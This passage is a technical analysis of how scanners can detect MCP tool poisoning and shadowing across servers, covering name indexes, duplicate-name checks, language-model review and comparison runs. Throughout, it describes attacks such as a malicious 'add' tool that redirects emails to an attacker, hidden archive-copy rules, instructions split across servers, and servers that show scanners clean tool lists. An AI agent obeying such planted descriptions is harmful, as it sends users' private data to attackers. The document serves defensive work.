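Toxic flows made up of benign tools meet this condition. Tools that read web pages, read private files and send messages are all in ordinary use, and a per-tool check can stop the combination only by flagging at least one of them for every user. Based on the figures in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, flagging every server with a tool that could play a part would flag 27.2 percent of the servers, while flagging only those with all three capabilities would flag two servers.

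A check of each tool alone can also miss a name collision if the attacker gives the impostor an ordinary description. A fake `send_email` is dangerous only because another server offers a tool with that name. Comparing tool names across servers is enough to detect the collision. Microsoft notes that the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, already raises an error if two servers offer tools with the same name.

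A check of one tool alone can also miss the problem with the description that asks for `list_tables`, because you need the rest of the set to tell whose tool that is. It can miss the look-alike compliance server for the same reason. A joint check can report that one supplier's text affects another supplier's mail tool, but someone still has to decide whether the supplier is entitled to do that.

Checking each tool alone can catch an attack whose text no honest developer would write, though it may still miss it. The redirecting `add` is the clearest case, since flagging it blocks no useful tool. Whether a scanner catches such text depends on its method, and simple pattern matching can do badly. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner, using only its pattern rules, on 1,907 agent sessions with MCP servers, including some sessions with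 tampering. The scanner flagged 15.9 percent of the sessions with tampering and 16.3 percent of those without, so its alerts did almost nothing to distinguish the two, partly because it missed paraphrased injected instructions. The paper was comparing the scanner with its own detectors, and it left out the language-model analysis that might have recognised a paraphrase.

The scanner also missed tampering that changed a server's code but not its descriptions. No check of descriptions can find this, whether it reads tools one at a time or together. Such a check also cannot find instructions in a tool's results or a rug pull after the scan. These misses are therefore not evidence for joint analysis.

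## Which tools a scanner has to examine together

The largest set of tools a joint check could compare is everything that public registries list. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) collected listings from 17 marketplaces, reduced them to 124,267 distinct server projects, and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code. If the effect of A on B is counted separately from the effect of B on A, these tools form about 1.8 trillion ordered pairs, very few of which will ever be loaded into the same agent.

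The installed set, meaning all the tools configured for one agent, is far smaller. The loaded set is the installed tools whose definitions the model can read at a given moment, which may be some or all of them. Some loaded definitions are left over from earlier work in the same conversation, and the model still reads them even if the current task doesn't need them.

### How agents load tools now

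Some large coding agents no longer load every tool definition at the start. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026, eight of which supported MCP. Claude Code had the most elaborate arrangement, with 43 tools and deferred loading, which keeps a definition out of the context until the model needs it. Mini-SWE-Agent had the simplest, a single tool for running shell commands.

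According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the tool definitions in a typical five-server setup take up about 55,000 tokens, and searching for tools on demand usually cuts this by over 85 percent. Models also choose the right tool less reliably once they have more than 30 to 50 available.

Claude Code has tool search on by default. At the start of a session, it loads only the tools' names and the server instructions into the context. In these instructions, a server's developer explains what the server is for. The model then searches for the tools it needs. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a search loads up to five tools by default, and they stay until the software compacts that part of the conversation, replacing it with something shorter to free space. GitHub's Copilot CLI loads every tool when there are fewer than about 30. Above that, it holds back MCP tools, and any tool the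 agent finds stays for the rest of the conversation.

On-demand loading often keeps a malicious description from reaching the model, but it protects less well against shadowing. Text that redirects another tool usually has to refer to that tool somehow, and the same words help a search for that tool find the malicious one too. Suppose the `add` tool from Invariant Labs' email experiment is one of a hundred tools, and the user asks the agent to send an email. When the agent searches for a mail tool, Anthropic's search could well return both `send_email` and `add`, because it covers descriptions as well as names and the description of `add` mentions `send_email`.

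Server developers can also put text into the context before any search. By default, Claude Code loads up to 4,096 characters of each server's instructions at the start. A developer can mark a tool so that its full definition loads then too, though the person who installs the server can override that mark. A scanner that reads only tool descriptions would miss anything hidden in the server instructions.

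Because text stays in an agent's context after a task ends, tools that no single task uses together can still end up there together. If an agent books a flight through the travel server in the morning and writes the euro invoice that afternoon in the same conversation, the rule about US dollars is still in its context, unless the software has compacted the conversation.

A scanner can't know before a conversation starts which tools will be loaded together, so checking all installed tools jointly is the safe choice. This produces some alerts about pairs that never share a context. A host could reduce these by running the check when tools load, comparing the few that a search returns with those already in the conversation. Anthropic lets developers supply their own tool search, which would be a natural place for the check, though it would delay the agent on every search.

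Even the installed set can be hard to determine. Claude Code lets a user switch a server off for one project and leave it on for others, so one computer may have several installed sets. Plugins can include their own servers, which start automatically, and Claude Code can fetch connectors from the user's Claude account. A scanner that reads a single configuration file may therefore check the wrong set.

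### Who can see the combination

A publisher knows its own server's tools but not what else a user has installed. A registry's staff can inspect many servers, one at a time. Marketplaces rarely list each server's tools, so Tang and colleagues had to work from source code.

A registry may also receive a different list of tools from the one a customer gets. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to vary its tools according to the credentials sent with the request, for example to offer only the tools the user has permission to use. A registry that scans with a test account may therefore miss tools that a paying customer's agent receives.

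Some companies route their agents' connections through a gateway, a shared service between the agents and the servers. The gateway can compare the tools from all the servers it connects, but not the tools from a server that an employee runs locally outside the gateway, or those built into the host.

| Who | Tools it can see | Can it see what is loaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Those of its own server | No |
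| Registry | Those of each listed server, separately | No |
| Gateway | Those of the servers it connects | Usually not |
| Scanner on the user's machine | The installed set, if it finds every configuration | No |
| Host | The installed set | Yes |
| Company that runs the model | Every definition the host sends | Yes |

The last row depends on how the host uses the model. Anthropic's own tool search runs on Anthropic's servers, so the host sends every definition with each request, including those it holds back from the model. Anthropic could in principle check them all together. It says it searches the definitions in memory and stores nothing after the response.

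A scanner that runs on the user's machine may still send data elsewhere. Agent Scan shares tool names and descriptions with Snyk, along with the agent applications it finds and their skills, which are packages of instructions that extend an agent. Snyk says the scanner does not store the contents or results of tool calls. Invariant Labs announced the scanner's first version in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), which disclosed that the company also collected data on how descriptions changed over time, for research. It advised people who didn't want to share their descriptions not to use the scanner.

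For public servers, this reveals little beyond which ones a person uses. Descriptions of a company's internal tools are more sensitive, since they may name its databases and explain how to query them. Invariant offered private deployments to interested companies. Snyk has separate interfaces for registries and blocks accounts that use the ordinary interface for large-scale scanning.

### The cost of comparing 96 tools

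Suppose a user has eight servers with 12 tools each. A scanner that reads each description once reads 96 descriptions. Each of the 96 tools could affect the 84 tools on other servers, which makes 96 × 84 = 8,064 ordered cross-server pairs. A ninth server with 12 tools adds 12 descriptions but 2 × 96 × 12 = 2,304 pairs, because each new tool could affect the 96 old ones and each old tool could affect the 12 new ones.

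A program that only compares words gets through 8,064 pairs almost at once. The numbers matter when a language model has to read each pair. Anthropic estimates that 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 tokens each, which gives these rough totals, leaving out the instructions to the model that does the checking:

| What the model reads at a time | Checks for 8 servers | Tokens read | Extra checks for a ninth server |
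|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 96 | 19,000–38,000 | 12 |
| Two servers, in one direction | 56 | 270,000–540,000 | 16 |
| Two tools, in one direction | 8,064 | 3.2–6.5 million | 2,304 |

The row that uses the fewest tokens reads one description at a time, so it is per-tool inspection and not a joint check. A scanner could put all 96 descriptions into a single request for the same number of tokens. That would cover every combination, but the model would have to notice one odd sentence among 96 descriptions. Comparing two servers at a time is a reasonable compromise, and asking about both directions in one request halves the number of requests to 28. Comparing pairs of tools gives the model the least to read at once, but it uses over 150 times as many tokens as the single request and covers only the harm that two tools can do together.

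### When a tool list changes

A joint verdict depends on both tools, so the scanner has to recheck it when either one changes. If one of the 96 descriptions changes, its new text could affect any of the 84 tools on the other seven servers, and text on those servers could affect the changed tool. The scanner therefore has to recheck 168 verdicts, while the other 7,896 still hold. It could store each verdict with hashes of the two definitions and repeat the check only when a hash changes.

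Pinning each description separately does not detect a change in which tool a description refers to. For example, a database tool's description may include an instruction to call `list_tables` first. If its own server stops offering `list_tables` and a newly installed server offers a tool of that name, the instruction now refers to the new server's tool. The description's text has not changed, so its hash still matches. A person who reviewed only the new tool would see an ordinary description.

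*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), which measured such attacks across several agent frameworks, also recommends pinning, and adds that a person should approve new or changed descriptions. It found that scanning descriptions for suspicious patterns without these measures rejected fewer than half of the attack scenarios. It would be sensible to run the joint check at approval, so the person could see which other tools the new text might affect.

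All of this requires knowing that a tool list has changed. MCP has a notice for that purpose, but a scanner can't rely on it. Under the July 2026 revision, a client has to open a notification stream and ask for the notices. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server replies with the types of notice it agrees to send, and may leave this one out. If the connection to a locally run server breaks, the client has to ask again. The protocol advises, but doesn't require, servers that support the notices to send them, and a malicious server can change its list without sending one. The notice doesn't specify what changed, so the client must fetch the new list and compare it with the old one.

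As a second signal, the same revision requires every tool list to carry a freshness time, which tells the client how long it may reuse its copy (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind this rule, McCaffrey (2026) calls the time an estimate and allows the server to change the list earlier. She acknowledges that a malicious server could set an excessively long time, but considers the risk minimal because clients may ignore it and fetch the list again.

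Clients do not always have a server's current tool list. The official Python library for MCP keeps a copy of the list by default and answers repeated requests from it until the freshness time runs out. Claude Code fetches a new list when it receives a change notice, but keeps the old one if that fetch fails. If its notification stream keeps closing, Claude Code limits how often it reopens the stream, and after five reopenings in an hour it may wait about six hours. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor's command-line agent ignored change notices until the session restarted.

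A scanner that fetches a fresh list may therefore check different text from what the agent is using. The agent may hold a poisoned description that the server has since cleaned up, or a harmless one that it is about to replace. The protocol also asks clients to identify themselves with each request, so a hostile server could recognise a scanner and send it a clean list, even though the protocol forbids lists that vary by connection. Checking the host's copy avoids both problems, but only the host, or software running inside it, can do that.

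### Keeping servers apart

Users can also load fewer tools together. If the user with eight servers splits them into two groups of four and uses a separate session for each group, the number of cross-server tool pairs falls from 8,064 to 3,456, and with one server per session there are none. Claude Code's switch for turning servers off in a project makes this fairly easy. Someone who has to install an unfamiliar weather server could at least turn it off in the project that handles mail.

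The agent can no longer combine tools from different groups. In *Breaking the Protocol*, full separation reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. A user can copy a result from one session to another by hand, but this takes time and may carry over instructions that an attacker hid in the result.

That experiment blocked the flow of data, but shadowing through metadata requires only that the model read one server's description while using another server's tool. A host could give each server a separate context and have a coordinating model pass tasks and results between them. No context would then contain descriptions from more than one server, and the agent could still read a file through one server and query a database through another. Instructions hidden in results would remain a danger because the coordinator would read those results.

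*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes Tool-Guard, a defence that validates each tool call the agent chooses before it runs. Tool-Guard separates tools only if a call fails this check. It then moves the chosen tool to a separate list, and the agent plans again with the two groups of descriptions kept apart. The agent can replan at most twice for the same call.

In the email experiment, the agent would choose `send_email` with the attacker's address. If the validation step detected that the user had named a different recipient, Tool-Guard would separate `send_email` from `add`, and the agent could rewrite the call without reading the malicious text. If the step missed the changed address, the email would go to the attacker as before.

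Tool-Guard can also separate whole servers instead of single tools. This suits MCP better, because a developer's instructions about their own tools, such as the one in the database tool's description to list the tables first, would stay with the tools they refer to.

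## Searching descriptions for references to another server's tools

The simplest joint check searches each tool's description for the names of other servers' tools. In Invariant's email experiment, the attacker had to tell the model which tool to misuse, so the description of the malicious `add` tool named `send_email`. A program can find that name without understanding the sentence around it, provided it knows which server supplies `send_email`.

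### The check step by step

A cross-reference check flags a description that mentions a tool or server other than its own. A scanner can do this in four steps:

1. Fetch the tool lists of all the installed servers.
2. Build an index that gives, for each tool name and server name, the server or servers it belongs to.
3. Go through every description, including those of the parameters, and look up each word in the index.
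4. When a word is a name that belongs only to other servers, raise an alert with the description, the name and the servers involved.

In symbols, let owners(n) be the set of servers to which the name n belongs, and let s be the server that supplied the description d. Then:

flag d ⟺ d contains a name n with owners(n) ≠ ∅ and s ∉ owners(n)

In the email experiment, the index lists `send_email` under the trusted server and `add` under the malicious one. The scanner raises an alert because the description of `add` mentions `send_email`, which the malicious server does not provide. If the user removes the mail server, `send_email` leaves the index and the alert disappears. A check of each tool alone could still flag `add`.

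Step 3 is complicated by the different ways a tool's name can be spelled. *MCP-Shield*, an open-source scanner, includes a sample attack that closely resembles Invariant's and contains both `send_email` and a prefixed form, `mcp_tool_send_email`. Most pattern-matching software treats an underscore as part of a word, so a whole-word search for `send_email` misses the prefixed form. A substring search finds both, but it also finds a tool called `search` inside "research". A scanner can instead split names into their parts and look for "send" followed by "email". This catches both forms and `sendEmail`, but it also matches the ordinary phrase "send email".

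The check takes little computation. For a user with eight servers and 96 tool descriptions, a scanner with the index in memory reads each description once instead of comparing the 8,064 cross-server pairs one by one. When the user adds a ninth server, the scanner checks the new server's 12 descriptions against the whole index and searches the 96 old ones for the new names. The check doesn't need a language model, so it could run on the user's machine without sending descriptions to anyone.

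### Rule E002 in mcp-scan and Agent Scan

When Invariant Labs released mcp-scan in April 2025, the scanner included a check for cross-references between servers, intended to detect tool shadowing. The check has the issue code E002, which means that a tool description refers to a tool from another server. Invariant Labs justified the check with the rule for developers that "MCP servers should be self-contained", and warned that such a reference carries a high risk of compromising the other tool's behaviour.

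E001 covers prompt injection in a description, and Invariant advised users to deactivate a tool with this finding immediately. E003 covers instructions that interfere with the agent's course of action. A scanner can apply both to one description alone, whereas E002 requires knowing which server supplies the other tool. The rules overlap on a crude attack and come apart on subtler text. Going by their wording, they would treat some examples as follows:

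| Description | E001 | E002 | E003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `add` that redirects email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The `add` that steals files through its own parameter | Yes | No | Yes |
| An email tool that tells the agent to list the same server's emails first | No | No | Yes, on a strict reading |
| A reporting tool whose developer suggests posting the report with another company's chat tool | No | Yes | Yes, on a strict reading |
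| The free weather tool with the archive-copy rule | Possibly | Only if "refers to" includes tools that the text does not name | Yes |

All three codes are issues, which Invariant told users to address as soon as possible, not warnings to monitor. A developer's harmless suggestion about a chat tool therefore gets the same rank as a prompt injection.

It is less clear how E002 recognises a reference, because Invariant's list of codes doesn't include the matching method. "Refers to" could mean that the description contains the other tool's exact name, or that a language model judged the text to be about that tool. The two methods would give different answers for the weather tool. Invariant's announcement mentions both local checks and calls to the company's own models through its Guardrails service, but doesn't specify which E002 uses.

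The same question is open for Agent Scan. Snyk requires an account token for a scan, but its instructions do not specify which checks run on the user's machine. A version of Agent Scan's README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, links the label "Tool Shadowing" to issue code E002. The README in Snyk's own repository still points to the issue codes, but it lists prompt injection, tool poisoning and toxic flows among what the scanner detects and does not mention shadowing separately. Anyone relying on Agent Scan to detect shadowing should test it with two harmless servers, one of which has a tool description that names a tool on the other.

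### What other scanners mean by a cross-tool rule

Other scanners advertise detection of shadowing or "cross-origin violations", a term for references from one server to another. *MCP-Shield* lists both. Its documentation includes a sample scan of two servers, a hostile one with five tools and a WhatsApp server with a single tool, `send_message`. The scanner reports shadowing in the hostile server's `sendEmail` tool because its description contains three phrases, including "When this tool is available" and "modify the behavior of". None of the three is a tool name, and the tool that the description targets, `send_email`, is not installed in the sample. These alerts therefore come from inspecting each tool separately, although they are labeled as shadowing.

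Another tool in the sample, `getFactOfTheDay`, does have a description that names a tool installed on the other server, `send_message`, and contains an instruction to change the recipient. Its alert lists only "Hidden instructions", at medium risk, and no cross-origin violation. A search for tool names would have found `send_message`. A search for server names might have missed the reference, because the text spells the server's name `mcp_whatsapp` while the configuration has `mcp-whatsapp`. The sample may come from an older version than the one users now install, but it doesn't demonstrate a working cross-origin check.

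*MCP-Shield* also has a safe list of trusted servers, which it skips when scanning and leaves out of cross-origin detection. Users will naturally list their mail and chat servers, whose tools an attacker would want to redirect. If the exclusion covers references to the listed servers as well as references from them, cross-origin detection will miss attempts to redirect those tools.

*mception*, a scanner that itself runs as an MCP server, has a rule called MCP-SH-001 for descriptions that name other tools. The rule runs while the program is examining one server's text and has only that server's tools to compare with, so it cannot tell a reference to another server's tool from a reference to a tool that doesn't exist. When a user audits a whole configuration, the program examines each server separately and then applies two rules to the combined result, one for duplicate tool names and one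 for combinations of capabilities. No documented step compares the names in one server's descriptions with the tools of another.

| Scanner | Rule about references | Does the rule depend on the other installed servers? | Documented check for duplicate names |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan (Invariant Labs) | E002 | Yes, by its wording | No |
| *MCP-Shield* | Shadowing phrases | No | No |
| *MCP-Shield* | Cross-origin violations | Yes, by its description | No |
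| *mception* | MCP-SH-001 | Apparently not | Yes, MCP-XCFG-001 |

A fourth scanner, a software library documented as *Crate aiguard_scanner_mcp*, puts cross-origin detection and the search for poisoned descriptions in separate modules, which makes sense because they need different inputs.

### Duplicate names and prefixes

The same index can reveal name collisions, since any name with more than one owner is a duplicate. Collisions can also hide references from the reference check. If an attacker's server also offers a tool called `send_email`, the condition s ∉ owners(n) fails, so the scanner treats a mention of `send_email` as a reference to the server's own tool and raises no alert. The scanner can avoid this by flagging any name that belongs to at least one other server, whether or not the describing server has a tool of that name. But with this stricter rule, two benign servers that both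 offer `search` cause alerts whenever either one's descriptions mention the tool. The scanner can handle the two problems separately by running the duplicate check first and asking the user to resolve collisions before the reference check.

A developer's account shows what unresolved collisions can do when all the servers are honest. Imoto, in *I Wired 8 MCP Servers Into One Claude Agent*, connected servers with 87 tools in total and received no warning of any kind. After six days he grouped the tools by name and found three pairs of duplicates:

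| Name | Servers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | Brave web search, local files | A web question became a search of his notes, which found nothing |
| `create_issue` | GitHub, Linear | An issue meant for GitHub went into a client's project, with details of a private database |
| `list_files` | Local files, Amazon S3 storage | A request about a small local folder filled the context with about 31,000 tokens of file data |

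In each case, Imoto found that the server loaded last received the call, but in Li and Gao's test of Cursor, the server listed first did. A scanner can therefore report that two tools collide, but predicting which one will run requires information about the host.

Imoto then gave each server a prefix, so that the two `search` tools became `brave_search` and `fs_search`, and added a check that stops the agent from starting if any duplicate remains. He reports that 22 percent of calls went to the wrong server before the change and none did in the six weeks after it. These figures come from one user, who doesn't give the number of calls behind them. He also describes a Claude Desktop configuration file but a prefix setting in Claude Code, so it is unclear which host produced the collisions. The prefixes added about four tokens per tool, or roughly 350 for all 87.

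A check for identical names misses near-duplicates such as `sendEmail` and `send_email`. A scanner can catch these by converting names to lower case and removing underscores and hyphens before comparing them. This also matches `websearch` with `web_search`. To match `search_web` as well, the scanner would have to ignore word order, but then `copy_local_to_remote` would match `copy_remote_to_local`, which does the opposite.

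Prefixes also change what a reference looks like. The setup instructions for one email server, hosted on the server directory Glama, explain that its `list_emails` tool appears as `email-mcp_list_emails` in the coding agent Vibe. Glama also shows the server's settings for several other hosts. The server's developer can't know which prefix each host will add and will probably use the bare name in the descriptions of other tools. If two installed email servers both offer `list_emails`, the prefixes distinguish the tools, but the bare name in a description could still refer to either. The scanner should index both forms of each name, and a host that prefixes tool names could also add the prefixes to a server's references to its own tools.

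### References without a name

The cross-reference check does not flag the weather tool whose description tells the agent to copy every email to a company archive. The description contains no tool name, but the word "email" is enough for a model with `send_email` available to apply the rule. The check does not flag the travel server's note about US dollars for the same reason.

A search for tool names flags the description of `getFactOfTheDay` only because its instruction mentions `send_message`. The instruction applies to "any messaging platform", so without that name it would still cover every messaging tool the user had, but the search would miss it. General wording also suits an attacker who publishes a server for strangers and can't know which tools each of them has installed. The check is therefore strongest against an attacker targeting a particular server.

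A scanner could extend the index from names to functions. It would assign each tool to a kind, such as messaging or file storage, and list words associated with each kind, such as "email", "message" and "recipient" for messaging. The archive-copy rule would then count as a reference to the mail server, but so would a calendar tool's description saying that guests receive an invitation by email, or a shop tool's request for the customer's email address. A match shows that two servers share a topic, and someone still has to check whether the text calls for a change in how the agent uses the other server's tool.

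A language model could make that judgement. *MCP-Shield* can optionally use Anthropic's Claude to answer five questions about a description, one of them on tool shadowing. In the sample output, Claude answers no to that question for a calculator that steals a private key. This is correct because the attack uses the calculator's own parameter.

### Ordinary words and honest notes

Many tools have everyday words for names. Li and Gao extracted 44,499 tools from Python servers in four public registries and found that the most common name shared by different servers was `add`, with 379 occurrences. Anyone who has installed a server with an `add` tool will get an alert for every description on another server that contains the word "add". In the email experiment, if the trusted server's developer had written that `send_email` can add attachments, the scanner would have reported that server for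 naming the attacker's tool.

Server names cause the same problem. Imoto's servers included `linear`, `github` and `filesystem`. A tool that fits a linear regression would trigger an alert about `linear`, his project-tracking server, and a tool that downloads code from GitHub would trigger one about his `github` server, although its developer meant the website.

A scanner can reduce these alerts by counting a single everyday word as a reference only if the text marks it as code or puts the word "tool" next to it. Names such as `execute_query`, which rarely appear in ordinary prose, would not need this restriction. An attacker can evade the rule by mentioning `search` without either signal, so each exception that reduces false alarms also causes some misses.

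Honest developers also refer to other tools deliberately. Glama's *mark_emails_as_read* shows an email tool whose description tells the agent to use `list_emails_metadata` first to get the email's identifier. A check that looks only for tool names would flag this description, but one that also considers ownership would not, because the same server supplies both tools. The reference also appears in a parameter's description, which is why step 3 has to include parameters.

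Directories encourage developers to mention sibling tools in descriptions. Glama's quality review gave a similar tool's usage guidance two out of five, partly because the description didn't compare the tool with a sibling that marks several emails at once. The review recommended wording like "use X instead of Y when Z". Following this advice breaks E003 on a strict reading, but it doesn't break E002 as long as X and Y are on the same server.

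E002 creates a real conflict only for notes about other suppliers' tools. The reporting server's developer may be trying to help by suggesting a chat tool for the finished report. There is still a good argument for Invariant's premise, because the developer doesn't know what the user has installed, and a bare name such as `list_tables` may refer to a different tool from the one intended. The user, or the company that set up the agent, does know what is installed and can put the same advice in the host's instructions.

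The premise fits less well when one company splits its product into several servers, for example one for mail and one for calendars. References between them are as legitimate as references within one server. A scanner could index tool names by supplier instead of by server, but it would need reliable evidence that the servers share a supplier. Asking the user to confirm the grouping once would be safer than trusting the server names.

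### The mark_email_as_handled case

Li and Gao give an example from a public registry in which the verdict depends on ownership. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and built MCPInspect, which screens a server before a user connects it. It found suspicious or vulnerable descriptions on 18 servers. They also report five servers whose descriptions name other tools. Cankurt found text about the order of calls on three of only 33 servers, so five can't be a full count of such references, and Li and Gao presumably counted something narrower.

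One of the five is `mcp-server-email`, whose `list_emails` description includes an instruction to call `mark_email_as_handled`. This could be an attack on another server, a harmless note or something in between, depending on who supplies `mark_email_as_handled`, which Li and Gao do not say. MCP.so's registry entry, *mcp-server-email MCP server*, describes a server that lets an assistant send and receive email. Ecosyste.ms' record of the code repository, *mcp-server-email*, adds that the server works through Gmail and runs from a single file, `server.py`. Neither lists the server's tools.

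The tool most likely belongs to the same server, because marking an email as handled goes naturally with listing emails, and a developer has little reason to send the agent to another server's tool for it. This is an inference from the names, and only the tool definitions in `server.py` would confirm it.

Li and Gao discuss the case under tool confusion, their term for a name collision, rather than shadowing. This makes sense if the description is honest. The instruction makes the agent likely to call `mark_email_as_handled` every time it lists emails, so an attacker who offered a tool with that name on another server might receive those calls without writing any instructions.

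A scanner on a user's machine doesn't have to guess, because it fetches the server's tool list before it checks any references. The index then leads to one of four outcomes:

| Who supplies `mark_email_as_handled`? | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| Only `mcp-server-email` | No alert |
| Only another installed server | Cross-reference alert |
| Both | Duplicate-name alert |
| No installed server | No alert, until the user installs a server that offers it |

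In the last case, the scanner could report the name as an unresolved reference. It would have to recognise `mark_email_as_handled` as a tool name without finding it in the index, which is easy for a name with underscores and much harder for one like `add`.

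## Testing whether one server's text changes how another's tools are used

A search for names flags some harmless references and, as *Think Twice Before You Act* points out, misses descriptions that influence other tools by referring to a type of task instead of a name. In the paper's example, an agent can transfer money. A verification tool's description tells the agent to confirm the user's identity before any financial operation, while a backup tool's poisoned description tells it to email the account details to an outside address before a transfer. Both descriptions add a step before a transfer, and a scanner has to recognize that only the second harms the user.

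A language model can read the tool descriptions and predict whether any of them would change how the agent uses another server's tool. Alternatively, a tester can run the agent with and without the suspect server and compare its tool calls.

### Reading descriptions with their owners marked

In the reading method, a scanner gives a language model the descriptions of several tools, each labelled with the server that supplied it. It asks whether any server's text would lead an agent to call another server's tool differently, or to make a call that it would otherwise not make. The answer should quote the sentence responsible and name its owner, the affected tool and the expected change, so that a person can check it. For some of the earlier examples, a good reader would report the following:

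| Text | Affected tool on another server | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| The `add` that redirects email | `send_email` | A fixed address replaces the recipient |
| The free weather tool with the archive-copy rule | Any mail tool | An extra recipient |
| The travel server's rule about US dollars | An invoicing tool | Possibly the wrong currency |
| A calendar tool that says guests receive an invitation by email | None | None |

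A search for tool names would find only the first. The reader needs the labels for cases like the instruction to call `list_tables` first, which is documentation if the same server supplies that tool and interference if another server does.

The text being scanned can also sway the model that reads it. A description might contain a forged label or a claim that the user has already approved the instruction. The scanner can guard against forged labels by keeping the real ones in a separate field that no server can write to, but this does little against persuasion. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, measured a related effect in Connor, their detector for malicious MCP servers. Without the component that separates a tool's stated function from instructions injected into its description, Connor caught 85.1 percent of malicious servers instead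 of 91.1 percent, because injected text made harmful actions look like part of the tool's purpose. Tool-Guard avoids the problem by keeping tool descriptions out of the context in which it checks a call. A model that reads the tool set jointly can't do that, because it has to judge the descriptions themselves.

### The whole set at once or two servers at a time

A scanner can put all the descriptions into one request or compare two servers at a time. With 96 descriptions in one request, the model may report several trivial interactions and miss the serious one. The scanner can repeat the request with the servers in a different order and keep every alert, but this produces more false alerts.

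Reading two servers at a time gives the model less to search through, but it can miss effects that involve a third server. An instruction can be split across several tool descriptions. If two servers each hold part of the instruction and the affected tool is on a third, the model sees either one part with the tool or both parts without it, and each pair may look harmless.

Honest servers can produce the same problem. Suppose a travel server's description specifies amounts in US dollars, and a note-taking server's description includes a request to use one currency throughout a conversation. Neither mentions invoices, but together they make the agent more likely to use a third server to write an invoice in dollars that should be in euros. Comparing three servers at a time would catch this, but it would take 56 requests for eight servers instead of the 28 for pairs, and it could still miss an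 effect that involves four.

If all the parts of an attack are on one server, a scanner that compares whole servers still examines them together, but one that compares single tools does not. An attacker therefore needs to control at least two of the user's installed servers to evade the whole-server scanner.

A compromise is to give the model one server's full text and a one-line summary of each tool on the other servers, which takes eight requests for eight servers. The summaries are enough to show that the archive-copy rule affects the mail tool. But they would leave out the note-taking server's sentence about currency, so the model could still miss effects that depend on the full text of several servers.

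However the scanner groups the descriptions, its model is predicting what another model will do. For this reason, Li and Gao treated suspicious text in a registry as a starting point. They checked whether a description contained instructions that could influence a model, then whether those instructions affected tool calls in a running host. They also checked whether the server was a deliberate demonstration of an attack. They identified six cases this way in the MCP.so registry.

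### Running the same request with and without the server

A comparison run tests the prediction directly. *Think Twice Before You Act* defines a successful attack in these terms. Let a_t be the agent's action at step t with the original descriptions, and a′_t its action with the poisoned ones. The attack succeeds if there is a step t* at which

a′_t* = a_mal ≠ a_t*

where a_mal is the action the attacker wants. In practice, one run of each kind isn't enough, because a language model can respond to the same request differently each time. A tester has to repeat both kinds of run and compare how often a given feature of the call appears:

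D = (share of runs with the server that show the feature) − (share of runs without it that show the feature)

The feature might be an extra call or a particular argument, such as a recipient the user did not name. D is 0 if the server makes no difference and 1 if the feature appears in every run with the server and in none without it.

In this invented example, an agent has a mail server and a newly installed calculator server. The tester repeatedly asks the agent, in a new conversation each time, to email a meeting agenda to a named colleague, and counts the calls to `send_email` that include any other recipient.

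| Invented example | Runs | Runs with an altered recipient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator server connected | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Calculator server removed | 20 | 0 | 0% |

D is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. If the calculator had no effect, the 18 altered runs would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40, and the probability that all 18 were runs with the calculator would be about 1 in 600 million.

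Smaller differences are much less convincing. If 3 of 20 runs with the server and 1 of 20 without it had an altered recipient, D would be 0.1, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30 percent of the time. A count of zero does not prove safety. If the text changes one call in ten, a tester has a 59 percent chance of seeing no change in five runs and a 12 percent chance of seeing none in 20.

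Agents' results vary considerably between runs even without an attack. *Think Twice Before You Act* ran its benchmark five times with Tool-Guard on and no poisoned descriptions. GPT-4o completed 69 percent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of more than four percentage points.

The tester should choose which features to compare before looking at the results. An email address is easy to compare, but the agent will word the body of the message differently in every run, so the tester might check only whether the body contains information that the user did not ask to send. If the tester compares 20 features and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive for each, on average one will appear to differ even when the other server's text has no effect.

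### What to compare the server with

Removing a server removes its tools as well as its text. The agent may then take a different approach because a tool is missing, or perform better because it has fewer definitions to read. A cleaner comparison keeps the server connected but replaces its descriptions with short, neutral ones, so that any difference in behavior comes from the original wording.

*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against instructions hidden in tool results, makes a similar comparison. It tests what the agent would do if the results still supplied the facts needed for the task but no longer steered the agent. AttriGuard prepares this neutral version of the results before considering any particular call, because building a separate version for each call would be circular. It then replays the run with the neutral version and uses a fuzzy test to decide whether the agent still makes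 the call.

*AttriGuard* also defines the overall steering power of the results using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence covers every possible call at once, whereas D covers one feature, but it is awkward for small samples. In the invented example, the divergence of the runs with the calculator from those without it would be infinite, because the altered recipient never appears without the calculator.

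A thorough test needs to both remove each server from the full set and add each one separately to a set the tester already trusts, because each method can miss interference that the other detects. If two servers both contain the archive-copy rule, removing either one leaves the other's text in place, so D is close to zero for both and the tester wrongly clears them. Adding each server separately to the trusted set would expose both. But if instructions are divided between two servers and only work together, adding either server alone produces no change, while removing either one from the full set makes the effect disappear.

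Testing uses far more tokens than reading the descriptions. For the user with eight servers and 96 tools, suppose a tester runs each of ten requests 20 times with all the servers and 20 times with each server removed. That makes 1,800 runs. At 200 to 400 tokens per tool definition, the definitions alone take up about 31 to 61 million tokens, even if the model reads them only once per run. Reading all the descriptions once takes 19,000 to 38,000 tokens. It makes sense to read everything and save the comparison runs for suspicious servers, although the runs will then not find anything the reader has missed entirely.

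### Requests, hosts and models on which nothing happens

A comparison run can show an effect only if the request triggers it, so the request has to involve the other servers' tools. If a tester only asks the agent to add numbers, the malicious `add` will appear to work normally. To find the redirected email, the tester has to ask for an email while `add` is connected. A sensible approach is to write one or more ordinary requests for each trusted tool, with particular attention to tools that send data, spend money or delete things.

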